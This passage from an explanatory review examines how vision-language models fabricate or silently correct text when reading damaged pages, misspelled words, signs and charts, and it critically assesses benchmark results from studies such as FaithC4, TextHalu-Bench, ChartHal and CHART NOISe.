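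A model's invented answer is sometimes right. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one frontier model correctly answered three quarters of the questions in earlier research without the image. The wording of a question can reveal a lot about the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces the behaviour to the same kind of training gap as in olmOCR. Ordinary training pairs each question with the right image, so it doesn't teach the model how to respond when the image is blank or the wrong one. The proposed remedy includes training the model to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

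After the training, the models no longer produced mirages for blank images. The remaining failures came from images of the expected type that didn't match the question. In an office, this might be an invoice from the right supplier but for the wrong month. Such images are harder because they do contain a date and a total, and the model has to detect that these belong to another document. The training also made the models decline some questions about valid images that they should have answered.

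The training changed only adapters, small sets of extra parameters, in the language model. This suggests that the visual tokens for a blank image already carried enough information to identify it as blank, but that the models had not learned to use that information before this training. It is less certain that the same holds for a small blot on an otherwise legible page, because the blot may change only one or two tokens among thousands.

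### Models of late 2026

The models tested in KIE-HVQA date from 2024 and 2025, and much better ones have replaced them. Two benchmarks from November 2026 include current models, although neither was designed to measure fabricated readings.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) collects 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Three people had to independently answer each question correctly before it was included, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. In the OCR category, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max answered 62.7% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so for 58.0%.

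GPT-6 Astra's 42% error rate can't be applied to ordinary text, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models found too easy. The OCR category covers other skills besides reading words, including finding where text is on a page, understanding layouts and recognising less common languages. A wrong answer could therefore be a fabricated reading, a misread letter or the right word from the wrong place. The result does show that the strongest models of late 2026 still fail on some text that ordinary people read without trouble.

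*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on consistency. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each with an easy question and three close variants. The original question was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

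Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbolic problems. This makes sense if the visual tokens have already lost the relevant detail, since more reasoning about the same tokens cannot recover it. A model that can zoom in and encode part of the image again may do better.

The 73% covers every kind of visual task in the exam, so it does not measure OCR alone. In one sample question, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. It could read every word correctly and still get a colour wrong. In another, it must count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, which involves no text.

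The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is more relevant to document work. A company may test a model on a sample form, get the right answer and then run it on ten thousand similar ones. Kelly and colleagues show that a model that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, even with easy questions. To find out how often current models fabricate the missing parts of a form, someone would have to test them on pairs like those in DocHallu.

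## Legible text replaced by a likelier word

Vision-language models sometimes replace a clearly printed, complete word with a more common one, usually when the printed word is odd and closely resembles the common one. To test for this, researchers alter the spelling of a text before rendering it as an image. The page is legible, and a faithful transcription has to reproduce the altered spelling.

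### Altered words on printed pages

Lee and colleagues, the Amazon researchers who gave the "prbolem" example, began with the digital text of 891 research papers and 815 documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They altered some of the words of four letters or more, skipping very common ones, and turned the results into page images. Each document had an unaltered version and three altered ones:

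- scrambled inner letters, so that "standard" became "sdanartd"
- random letters, as in "xkpmewqi"
- look-alike letters, as in "stsnbard"

The VLMs were instructed to convert each page to Markdown, a simple text format, without adding anything. The instruction did not mention unusual spellings.

The main score was word-level F1, which combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of the document's words that appear in the output. The table shows how many percentage points F1 changed between the unaltered research papers and each altered version.

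| System | Type | Random | Scrambled | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Pipeline | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| GLM-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | OCR-specialised VLM | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| MinerU 2.5 | OCR-specialised VLM | −2.2 | −3.2 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialised VLM | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General-purpose VLM | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 |
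| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose VLM | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 |

The row for Qwen3-VL-235B is the best evidence of rewriting. The model lost 6.5 points on scrambled words but only 1.9 on random strings, which are just as sharp and look even less like real words. A tendency to substitute a similar real word would explain that difference, but difficulty seeing the letters would not.

The look-alike column is harder to interpret because misreading a letter's shape can also bring the word closer to the original. For example, a system that mistakes the second "s" in "stsnbard" for an "a" gets closer to "standard". Even Tesseract returned the original word in 15% of its failures on look-alike words in the papers. It never did so for scrambled words, where confusing similar shapes would not put the letters back in order.

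Lee and colleagues also report how often each system returned the original word, as a percentage of the altered words it got wrong. For Qwen3-VL-235B on look-alike words, the figure is 80%. GLM-OCR got few altered words wrong, so its F1 fell by only 1.6 points, but its figure is still 66%.

### Errors in words that nobody altered

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues released a fuller study that tested 15 systems on a new benchmark, FaithC4. The benchmark has 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered. On the English pages, word error rates rose by at most 0.7 points for the two pipelines, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for OCR-specialised VLMs and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose VLMs. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, rose by at most 0.2 points, so a VLM can copy odd spellings about as faithfully as a pipeline.

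This version again gives the original-word figures as shares of failures, although the text describes them as shares of altered words. Multiplying each figure by the system's error rate on altered words gives a rough estimate of the share of altered words the system restored. The table shows these estimates for scrambled English words.

| System | Errors on clean pages | Errors on unaltered words | Errors on altered words | Share of those errors that restored the original | Share of all altered words restored |
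|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 2.45% | 3.37% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 2.93% | 3.95% | 31% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42% | 3.76% | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34% | 7.89% | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% |

Most scrambled words were therefore transcribed correctly, and most errors were in words that had not been scrambled. The average English page had about 44 scrambled words and 555 others. At the rates in the table, Qwen3-VL-4B would get fewer than two of the scrambled words and about 16 of the others wrong. On a clean page, it would make about two errors. It would restore a scrambled word to its original form about once every two pages.

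Lee and colleagues emphasise that errors also spread to unaltered words, which Qwen3-VL-4B misread at 7.3 times its clean-page error rate. Based on their figures, the increase for olmOCR was even larger, about ninefold. They suspect that rewriting and the spread of errors have a common cause, because systems that restore more words also tend to make more errors elsewhere.

Another possible explanation is that the models skip text. The error count includes missing words, and a skipped line removes altered and unaltered words alike, which would explain why the two groups have such similar error rates. Counting wrong and missing words separately would help to settle this. Even if the models do skip text, it would still be unclear why a few scrambled words cause it.

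Lee and colleagues conclude that pipelines are the most faithful and general-purpose VLMs the least in all three languages, but there are large exceptions in Chinese and Korean. In Chinese, where they replaced characters but did not scramble them, GPT-5.4-mini's character error rate rose by 2.3 points, while Qwen3-VL-4B's did not rise. In Korean, Tesseract had the largest increase of any system on random characters, 3.6 points, and its word error rate on unaltered pages was already 40%.

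Larger models read clean text better but are not much more faithful to altered text. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters had a lower error rate on clean English pages than the 4-billion-parameter version, but scrambling raised both error rates by about 1.5 points.

An explicit instruction helped more. Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B that the page might contain typos and not to correct any words. The error rate on scrambled pages fell from 2.33% to 1.73%, but the rate on clean pages more than doubled, from 0.29% to 0.66%. The increase from scrambling therefore fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points. A user whose documents contain few typos would be better off without the instruction.

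Product codes are a practical example of text that doesn't resemble a likely word. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems extract Amazon's ten-character codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, from 150 real documents. Five VLMs that read the page images directly had F1 scores between 35% and 94%. Seven OCR systems that passed their text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for extraction scored between 74% and 99%. This comparison favours the OCR systems because Claude is a much stronger model than the small VLMs, which had to both read the page and pick out the codes.

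### Signs and labels

Software for reading signs had a similar weakness before VLMs took over the task. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, found that every recogniser they examined did better on words from its training vocabulary than on other words, a tendency they called vocabulary reliance. Attention-based decoders, which write a word one character at a time, were weak on new words, while systems that classified each part of the image separately made better use of the visible shapes.

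By 2022 the problem was well enough known for researchers to hold a competition on it, which the *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) describes. *CLIPTER* (2023) points out that words outside the vocabulary are often prices, names, dates and phone numbers, which tend to be what people read signs for.

Liu and colleagues, who edited "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", built the benchmark TextHalu-Bench to test VLMs on such text. They chose 1,730 samples from public collections of photographs, including road scenes, licence plates and industrial labels, and favoured isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. In one task, the model lists all the words it can see. In the other, it answers a multiple-choice question about the text. The wrong options can be a look-alike spelling, a related word or a word from elsewhere in the same picture. The final score is the average F1 of the two tasks.

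People scored 96.8, compared with 45.3 for GPT-4o and 43.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 48.3. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

The 50-point gap between GPT-4o and people measures more than rewriting, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included faint, partly covered and oddly printed text. A model can also lose points by misreading a letter or missing a word. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) makes this objection to all studies that score a transcription of a single fixed image against the correct text. Such a score cannot separate substituted words from other errors or show how much the surrounding scene contributed. A better test would put "MOTEL" and "MMOTEL" on the same sign in the same lettering. If a model reads the ordinary word correctly and fails only on the altered one,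 the lettering does not explain the error.

### Does attention explain the substitutions?

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, tokens receive information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. Liu and colleagues investigated whether the layers that give more attention weight to the text in an image also favour the correct reading.

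They defined the text-region attention score of a layer ℓ as

A(ℓ) = Σᵢ∈I Σⱼ∈T αᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ∈I Σⱼ∈I αᵢⱼ

Here I is the set of all visual tokens, T is the subset that lies on the text, and αᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. The score is the share of attention among visual tokens that goes to the text. If an image has 784 visual tokens and a sign covers 20 of them, evenly spread attention would give a score of 20 ÷ 784, or 2.6%. A layer that scores 10% gives the sign about four times that share.

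For the tendency to hallucinate, they applied the model's final output step to the intermediate results of each layer and compared the probabilities of the wrong and the right token:

S(ℓ) = p(wrong) ÷ [p(wrong) + p(right)]

A layer that gives the wrong token a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.1 has a score of 0.75. Across the layers of two models, tested on three benchmarks, the rank correlation between this score and the score for attention to the text was between −0.68 and −0.80. Layers that attended more to the text tended to favour the wrong reading less.

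This correlation across layers is weak evidence for the causal relationship that Liu and colleagues think it suggests. Many things change from the early layers to the late ones, and two measures that both change with depth will be correlated even if neither affects the other, just as shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The analysis also covers only wrong answers, so it does not show whether attention was higher when the models read correctly. The formula measures attention between parts of the image, not from the point where the model is about to write its answer.

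The fix that Liu and colleagues propose does change the model's calculations, and it needs no training. Its first part, ZoomText, estimates where the text is. It selects the 128 visual tokens that receive the most attention from the question, then filters out those whose attention hardly changes between the first and last layers, since these are probably background. The second part, Grounded Layer Correction, finds the layer with the highest text-region score and mixes its results into those of the final layer:

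corrected result = 0.9 × final layer + 0.1 × selected layer

The fix raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on TextHalu-Bench from 48.3 to 53.8 and raised the score of Mini-Monkey, a small model, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text poorly, gained only 0.6 points. Asking Mini-Monkey to check its answer against the image instead added 0.3 points, and training it on about 10,000 images with edited text added 1.0. The fix increased Qwen2.5-VL's processing time by about a third in a speed test.

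A gain of 4 to 5.5 points is useful, but it does not establish what causes the misreadings, because the method adds information from an earlier layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Earlier layers may contain visual detail that later ones lose. Mini-Monkey kept 3.3 points of its 4.1-point gain when Liu and colleagues removed the step that filters out background, so the fix does not depend much on locating the text precisely. A direct test would increase attention to the sign in one layer, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model's answer changes from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL".

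Lee and colleagues found that extra attention to a misspelled word did not always prevent a model from correcting it. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the look-alike cases, but never when the letters were random. In several early and late layers, it attended more to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled normally, up to 2.1 times as much. They conclude that the model detects the odd spelling but fails to act on it.

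They offer a different explanation for when rewriting happens. They compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its state for the same word in its normal spelling. In the half of the scrambled cases where the two states differed most, the model never restored the original word. Of its 20 restorations, 19 came from the quarter where the states were most alike. However, they measured this in the last layer, whose output directly determines the first token of the answer. If the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, the two states will be similar, so the finding is nearly circular. A similarity that appeared in much earlier layers would be more informative, but up to layer 12 the states were almost identical for every kind of alteration.

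Word length is a more practical clue. The model restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling a long word usually moves more letters, so the result looks less like the original.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues extended these tests to printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic, using five VLMs and two conventional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract. On real scans, a Kraken model trained on similar books had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic, 3.1%, and tied with the VLM LightOnOCR in Greek at 4.1%. Tesseract did worse than most of the VLMs in Greek and all of them in Arabic.

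When the VLMs got the letters of a word wrong, they produced another real word more often than the conventional recognisers did. In Arabic, this happened in 44.5% of such errors, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. A wrong word can be a real one by accident, as the conventional recognisers' results show.

The researchers then created clean page images with altered text. Changing the word order had little effect, with a median increase in character error rate of no more than 1.7 points for any VLM. Shuffling the letters across each sentence, while keeping the word lengths, raised error rates by 13 to 42 points for the VLMs in Greek and by 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points for the conventional recognisers in both languages. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that an earlier study of DeepSeek-OCR found the same contrast between VLMs and pipelines.

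These figures show that VLMs depend on familiar letter sequences, but not necessarily that they replace strange words with real ones. Such thorough shuffling usually leaves no obvious word to restore. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be more sensitive to unfamiliar sequences.

Their analysis of individual tokens comes closer to the question of whether a model used the image. For each token t in a model's own transcription, they calculated the image gain:

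gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already written. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0 means the image did not change the token's probability, and a gain of 1.4 means the image made the token about four times as likely.

In Greek, olmOCR's whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than its small letter confusions did, but Qwen3-VL-8B's depended more. The median gain for olmOCR's substitutions was 0.17, so the image made a typical token only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, meaning about seven times as likely. In Arabic, substitutions had lower median gains than small confusions in all three models tested, but the medians were still between 1.5 and 3.5. The image therefore made a typical wrong token at least four times as likely, so the models were not relying on the language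 prior alone.

A low gain is also hard to interpret when a word has several tokens. Once a model has written "sinc", the rest of "sincerely" is easy to predict without the image, even if the model used the image for the beginning. The gain of the first wrong token would be a better measure of where the substitution came from.

If the language prior causes these errors, weakening it should reduce them. Two existing methods try this by running the model twice for each token and subtracting part of one result from the other. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) compares the original image with a noisy copy. M3ID compares the model's scores with and without the image, and gives the comparison more weight as the output grows longer:

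new score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

Suppose a model gives "MOTEL" a score of 5 with the image and 4 without it, and gives "MMOTEL" 4.5 and 2. With w at 0.5, the new scores are 5.5 and 5.75, so the model now writes "MMOTEL". But the formula also penalises common words that are on the page, so if the sign did say "MOTEL", the same calculation could make a correct reading wrong.

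Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods and also had Qwen3-VL-8B correct the finished transcriptions without access to the image. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Language and model | VCD | M3ID | Text-only correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −1.06 | −0.28 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
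| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.87 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.50 | +2.91 | +2.38 |

M3ID helped in Greek but did serious harm in Arabic. VCD helped in Arabic and made no statistically significant difference to these models in Greek. Language may not be the only reason, because the models read whole pages in Greek but single lines in Arabic. A developer who tested M3ID only on the Greek pages would have good reason to adopt it, and their Arabic transcriptions would then get worse.

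Another approach was to block every token that contained letters from the wrong alphabet. In Greek, this raised every VLM's median error rate by 12 to 75 points. One likely reason is that few tokens pass the Greek filter. Qwen3-VL-2B's vocabulary has only 769, compared with 4,197 for Arabic. The Arabic filter made little difference to four of the five VLMs. The exception was DeepSeek-OCR, whose error rate rose by 79 points even though it kept about the same share of its vocabulary as the others, so vocabulary size does not explain its result.

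### When the correction is welcome

One reasonable defence of rewriting is that most people want to know what a text means. A tourist who photographs a menu for translation will find "chicken" more useful than "chikcen", and someone searching scanned letters will type the normal spelling.

Correcting the text can also be the task itself. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,229 photographs of signs, menus and labels in Chinese and English, some with real spelling mistakes and some without. A model has to find and correct each mistake, often using the rest of the picture. In one photograph, a bakery sign has "tongues" where it should have "tongs". A spellchecker would accept either word, but the setting makes the mistake clear.

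On this benchmark, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 had an F1 score of 76.2 for correcting every mistake in an image, compared with 73.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.4 for GPT-5.4. In a smaller comparison with older models, people fully corrected 82 of 100 images and the best model fully corrected 57. Models also reported mistakes that weren't there. About one in five of the images Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged had no mistake, although this proportion depends on how many correct images the test includes.

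These results weaken the case for silent correction. If models often miss or invent mistakes when told to look for them, there is little reason to trust the changes they make unasked. These changes are also inconsistent. In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues saw Qwen 3.6 correct the misspelling "avejas" but leave "permamentes" unchanged.

Correction is unwelcome when the reader needs the exact spelling. A teacher who uses a VLM to transcribe handwritten spelling tests needs the pupils' mistakes, and a bank that checks a surname needs "Browne" to stay "Browne". Zhang and colleagues require the model to list each mistake beside its correction, a format that would suit both these readers and the tourist.

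## Invented values in charts and tables

Charts and tables consist largely of numbers. Hwang and colleagues found that models fabricate numbers more often than words when reading the damaged documents in DocHallu. Charts also pose a difficulty that pages of text do not, because much of their data is not printed and a reader has to measure it.

### Reading a value and estimating one

Suppose a bar chart compares a company's sales by region. The bar for the north is labeled "52", so a model can read its value. The bar for the south has no label and ends between the gridlines for 40 and 50, so the model has to estimate its value. The company also sells in the west, but the chart has no bar for that region. If the model returns a table with 52, 47.3 and 38.5 for the three regions, the numbers look equally reliable, but only the 52 was read from the chart. The 47.3 is an estimate that is more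 precise than the chart allows, and the 38.5 is made up.

On an evenly spaced axis, the estimate is

value = lower gridline + (bar's height above it ÷ distance between gridlines) × step

Suppose a chart has gridlines every 10 units, spaced 30 pixels apart, and a bar ends 22 pixels above the 40 line. The bar's value is then 40 + 22/30 × 10, or 47.33. Each pixel is worth a third of a unit, so the drawing supports a reading of "about 47" but not "47.3". To support one decimal place, the gridlines would have to be at least 100 pixels apart, and the model would have to locate the top of the bar to the exact pixel.

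Models read chart values less precisely when the values aren't printed. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts twice, once with printed values and once without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the data. The average error was 1.3% of the true value with labels and 7.2% without. For a true value of 47, a 7.2% error is more than 3 units, so even the 7 would be doubtful. A few very bad estimates may have raised the average, in which case most errors would be smaller.

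The same researchers then built a benchmark of 3,600 charts with 33,757 data points and no printed values. The model receives a table with the headings filled in and must supply the numbers. The error for each number is its distance from the true value, divided by the largest value in the chart. Here are the average errors for some models, in per cent.

| Model | All charts | Bar | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
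| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| Trained 7B model | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

On radar charts, which plot values along spokes from a centre, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average errors above 25%. That is worse than writing down the midpoint every time, which would give an average error of 25% if the true values were spread evenly between zero and the maximum. The models may have invented the numbers, but attaching correct numbers to the wrong spokes would also produce errors of roughly this size, and the averages don't show which happened. A practitioner interviewed by He, Peng and colleagues described a clearer case of fabrication, in which a model often repeated one value in several consecutive cells.

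Under the scoring rules, a model that can't read a bar always does better by guessing than by leaving the cell empty. An empty cell counts as an error of 100%, whereas the midpoint of the scale can never be more than 50% off if all the values are positive. Words such as "about" don't affect the score, because the scoring software extracts only the number.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, penalizes caution less. It sets out how much each kind of error should lower a score. A hedged value loses no points, and a range such as 45–50 in place of a single value is a minor error. A value that is 8% to 15% off is a critical error. Small differences are acceptable where a reader has to estimate from the axis, but they count as transcription errors where the chart has printed labels. The list of chart errors does not include false precision, so "47.3" and "about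 47" would presumably score the same.

### Data that a chart does not contain

A user may also ask about something the chart leaves out, such as sales in the west. Researchers have catalogued factual errors in chart captions since at least 2023, when the CHOCOLATE study appeared, but captioning rarely tests this situation because the model isn't asked for a particular value. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked and corrected them.

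ChartHal sorts its questions in two ways. They can be descriptive (asking for something a reader could take straight from a chart), require reasoning, or be open-ended. They also differ in how they relate to the chart:

- 344 ask for a detail that the chart lacks, such as a year or category.
- 269 concern a topic that has nothing to do with the chart.
- 210 start from a false statement about the chart.
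- 239 are ordinary questions that the chart can answer.

The benchmark has 12 categories, one for each combination of the three question types and the four relations. GPT-4o marked each response as acceptable or not. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, scored 34.46% overall, but this figure combines very different results.

| Model | Absent detail | Unrelated topic | False premise | Ordinary question | Overall |
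|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 29.1 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 70.7 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 79.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 50.6 | 54.2 |

Only the absent-detail column is directly relevant to invented values, and GPT-5 failed 71% of the questions in it. Even this column is a little too broad, because the missing detail was not always a number and 88 of the questions were open-ended. For those 88, a speculative answer was acceptable if the model made its uncertainty clear.

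The other unanswerable questions test different faults. If a user shows a model a rainfall chart and asks about wheat prices, a model that answers from general knowledge fails the question, but it has not necessarily claimed to read the answer from the chart. A question with a false premise tests whether the model will contradict the user, and a model could read every bar correctly and still go along with the user's mistake.

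The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of questions, since more than three quarters are unanswerable. A program that replied "the chart does not show this" to everything should pass the 613 questions about absent details and unrelated topics, which would give it at least 57.7%, more than any of the models. GPT-5-mini did best on ordinary questions but was among the worst on absent details, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on absent details and was mediocre on ordinary questions. These scores may reflect how readily each model declines to answer as much as how well it reads charts.

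The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues wanted ChartHal to imitate ordinary use, so they left out any instruction that a model may call a question unanswerable. They tested such an instruction on the unanswerable questions in CharXiv, an earlier benchmark. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.0% with the instruction and 1.4% without it, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.6% and 18.0%.

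They conclude that the instruction makes models too inclined to abstain. Their experiment can't establish this, because it included no answerable questions for a model to wrongly decline. It does show that a low ChartHal score reflects how a model behaves without the instruction. A company that extracts data from charts can add the instruction to its prompt, and should then check how many correct answers it loses.

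### Remedies tested on ChartHal

Wang and colleagues tried three existing remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old open model that scored only 4.14% without them. HA-DPO, which trains a model to prefer accurate answers to hallucinated ones, left the score almost unchanged at 4.05%. Visual Contrastive Decoding, which compares the original image with a noisy copy, raised it to 6.78%. Woodpecker, which uses object detectors to correct the answer afterwards, raised it to 11.21%.

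Woodpecker's gain came partly from the relevant questions, where LLaVA went from 2.9% to 16.6%. But Woodpecker lowered the overall score of the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 54.2% to 51.4%. Qwen's score on absent details rose by about one point, while its score on ordinary questions fell from 50.6% to 43.1%. This is a poor trade for anyone whose charts usually contain the answer. The detectors help a model that reads charts poorly, but their mistakes do more harm to a model that already reads them fairly well.

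More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5 scored 30.8% on absent details at its default setting and 29.1% at high effort. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers have since replaced them.

### Blurred and covered charts

Photocopying a report can make the values in its charts hard to read. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), Shin, Sampson and colleagues introduced CHART NOISe, a test built on 100 complex charts. Each multiple-choice question asks the model to find the one false statement about a chart, a format borrowed from the English section of South Korea's university entrance exam. They applied ten kinds of damage to the chart images at two levels of severity. Separately, they covered up to 7% of the image, either in places selected for their text and visual importance or in less carefully chosen places such as the corners.

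The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100. Numbers in brackets count the responses that contained a complaint about the image or a request for clarification.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Important areas covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Corners covered | 67 | 69 | 86 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
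| Heavy Gaussian noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Heavy defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Heavy motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |

Shin and colleagues describe five types of error in the models' explanations. In value fabrication, the model gives a wrong number, and in trend misinterpretation, it reports a rise where the chart shows a fall. In entity confusion, it mixes up elements such as two lines. It may also add a step of reasoning that the chart does not support. The last type, drift, occurs when the model converts the chart to a table before answering. If it puts the 2019 value in the row for 2020, any answer that uses that row will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

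They say that these errors became more frequent on damaged charts, but they give no counts. The accuracy figures don't isolate these errors, because a model that picks the wrong statement may have invented a value, confused two lines or made a mistake in logic. "Value fabrication" is also broader here than the definition of a fabricated reading, since it seems to include any wrong number, even a misread digit.

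The bracketed numbers are more informative about fabrication than the accuracy is. Across the three kinds of blur at the heavier setting, the models flagged a problem with the image in 109 of 900 cases. Across the other seven kinds of damage, they flagged one in 6 of 2,100 cases, although people could not read some of those charts. The models also often did not mention that part of a chart was covered.

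The accuracy column may count objections as errors. Under heavy defocus blur, GPT-4o gave 54 correct answers and 20 objections on 100 questions. If the objections were counted as wrong, it got 68% of the other 80 questions right, close to its 70% on the original charts. Most of the apparent decline in that condition would then come from sensible caution.

For heavy contrast changes, Gaussian blur and impulse noise, Claude's published results are identical to Gemini's, including the number of objections. One such match could be chance, but three suggest a copying error. Differences of a few points between conditions may also be due to chance, because there were only 100 questions.

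### Documents compared with charts and tables

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, compared the effect of image damage on charts and tables with its effect on other kinds of text. Of the 812 questions in their benchmark, OCR-Robust, 482 concern documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and similar material, and 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They tested 18 systems on clean images and on images damaged by glass blur, motion blur, stretching, snow or a shift between the colour layers, each at three levels.

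They used the following measures, where "accuracy" is the share of questions a system gets right:

- average retention = the mean, over the 15 damaged conditions, of damaged accuracy ÷ clean accuracy, with each ratio capped at 1
- worst-case retention = lowest damaged accuracy ÷ clean accuracy
- robustness index = ∛(clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention)

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had a clean accuracy of 0.782 on charts, tables and diagrams, the highest of any system. Its average retention was 0.892 and its worst-case retention 0.624, so its robustness index, the cube root of the product of all three numbers, was 0.758. In its worst condition it got about 49% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower clean accuracy, 71.5%, but never fell below about 62%. Someone choosing a model for photographs of printed reports would probably be better off with Gemini, despite its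 lower clean accuracy.

Average worst-case retention was 0.826 for document-like images and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues conclude that structured content is substantially more fragile. This holds for the worst case, but average retention differed much less, at about 0.94 for documents and 0.91 for structured content. Most kinds of damage therefore affected the two groups to a similar degree.

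Much of the worst-case gap came from the colour shift, which moves the image's red, green and blue layers apart by three to five pixels. Several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on structured content at the highest setting, probably because the shift splits a thin chart line into several coloured ones that may no longer match the legend. Letters on a page would have coloured fringes but keep their shapes.

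A weak system can also score well on retention. A combination of PaddleOCR-VL and GPT-5.1 was the only system with better worst-case retention on structured content (0.805) than on documents (0.753). But it answered only 26.4% of the structured questions correctly on clean images, so it had little accuracy to lose.

OCR-Robust counts wrong answers without separating fabricated readings from other errors. Models were told to give only the answer, which left no natural place to say that a label was illegible.

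### Charts and current models

Two 2026 benchmarks test whether models can recover all the data in a chart. One of them, *EpiCurveBench* (2026), uses 1,000 real charts of disease outbreaks from 37 countries, the oldest from 1849. Converting a complex one into numbers can take a person up to three hours. Leading VLMs score above 89% on a common measure of similarity when charts are simple, with clearly printed values, but on the outbreak charts even models that could reason at length and use tools fell well short of usable quality.

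Doulcet and colleagues tested newer models on 1,025 charts in business documents. Most general-purpose VLMs scored much lower on charts than on tables. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.1 out of 100 on charts and 94.1 on tables, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.2 and 92.8. LlamaParse had the highest chart score, 92.6. It is a document parser sold by LlamaIndex, the researchers' own company.

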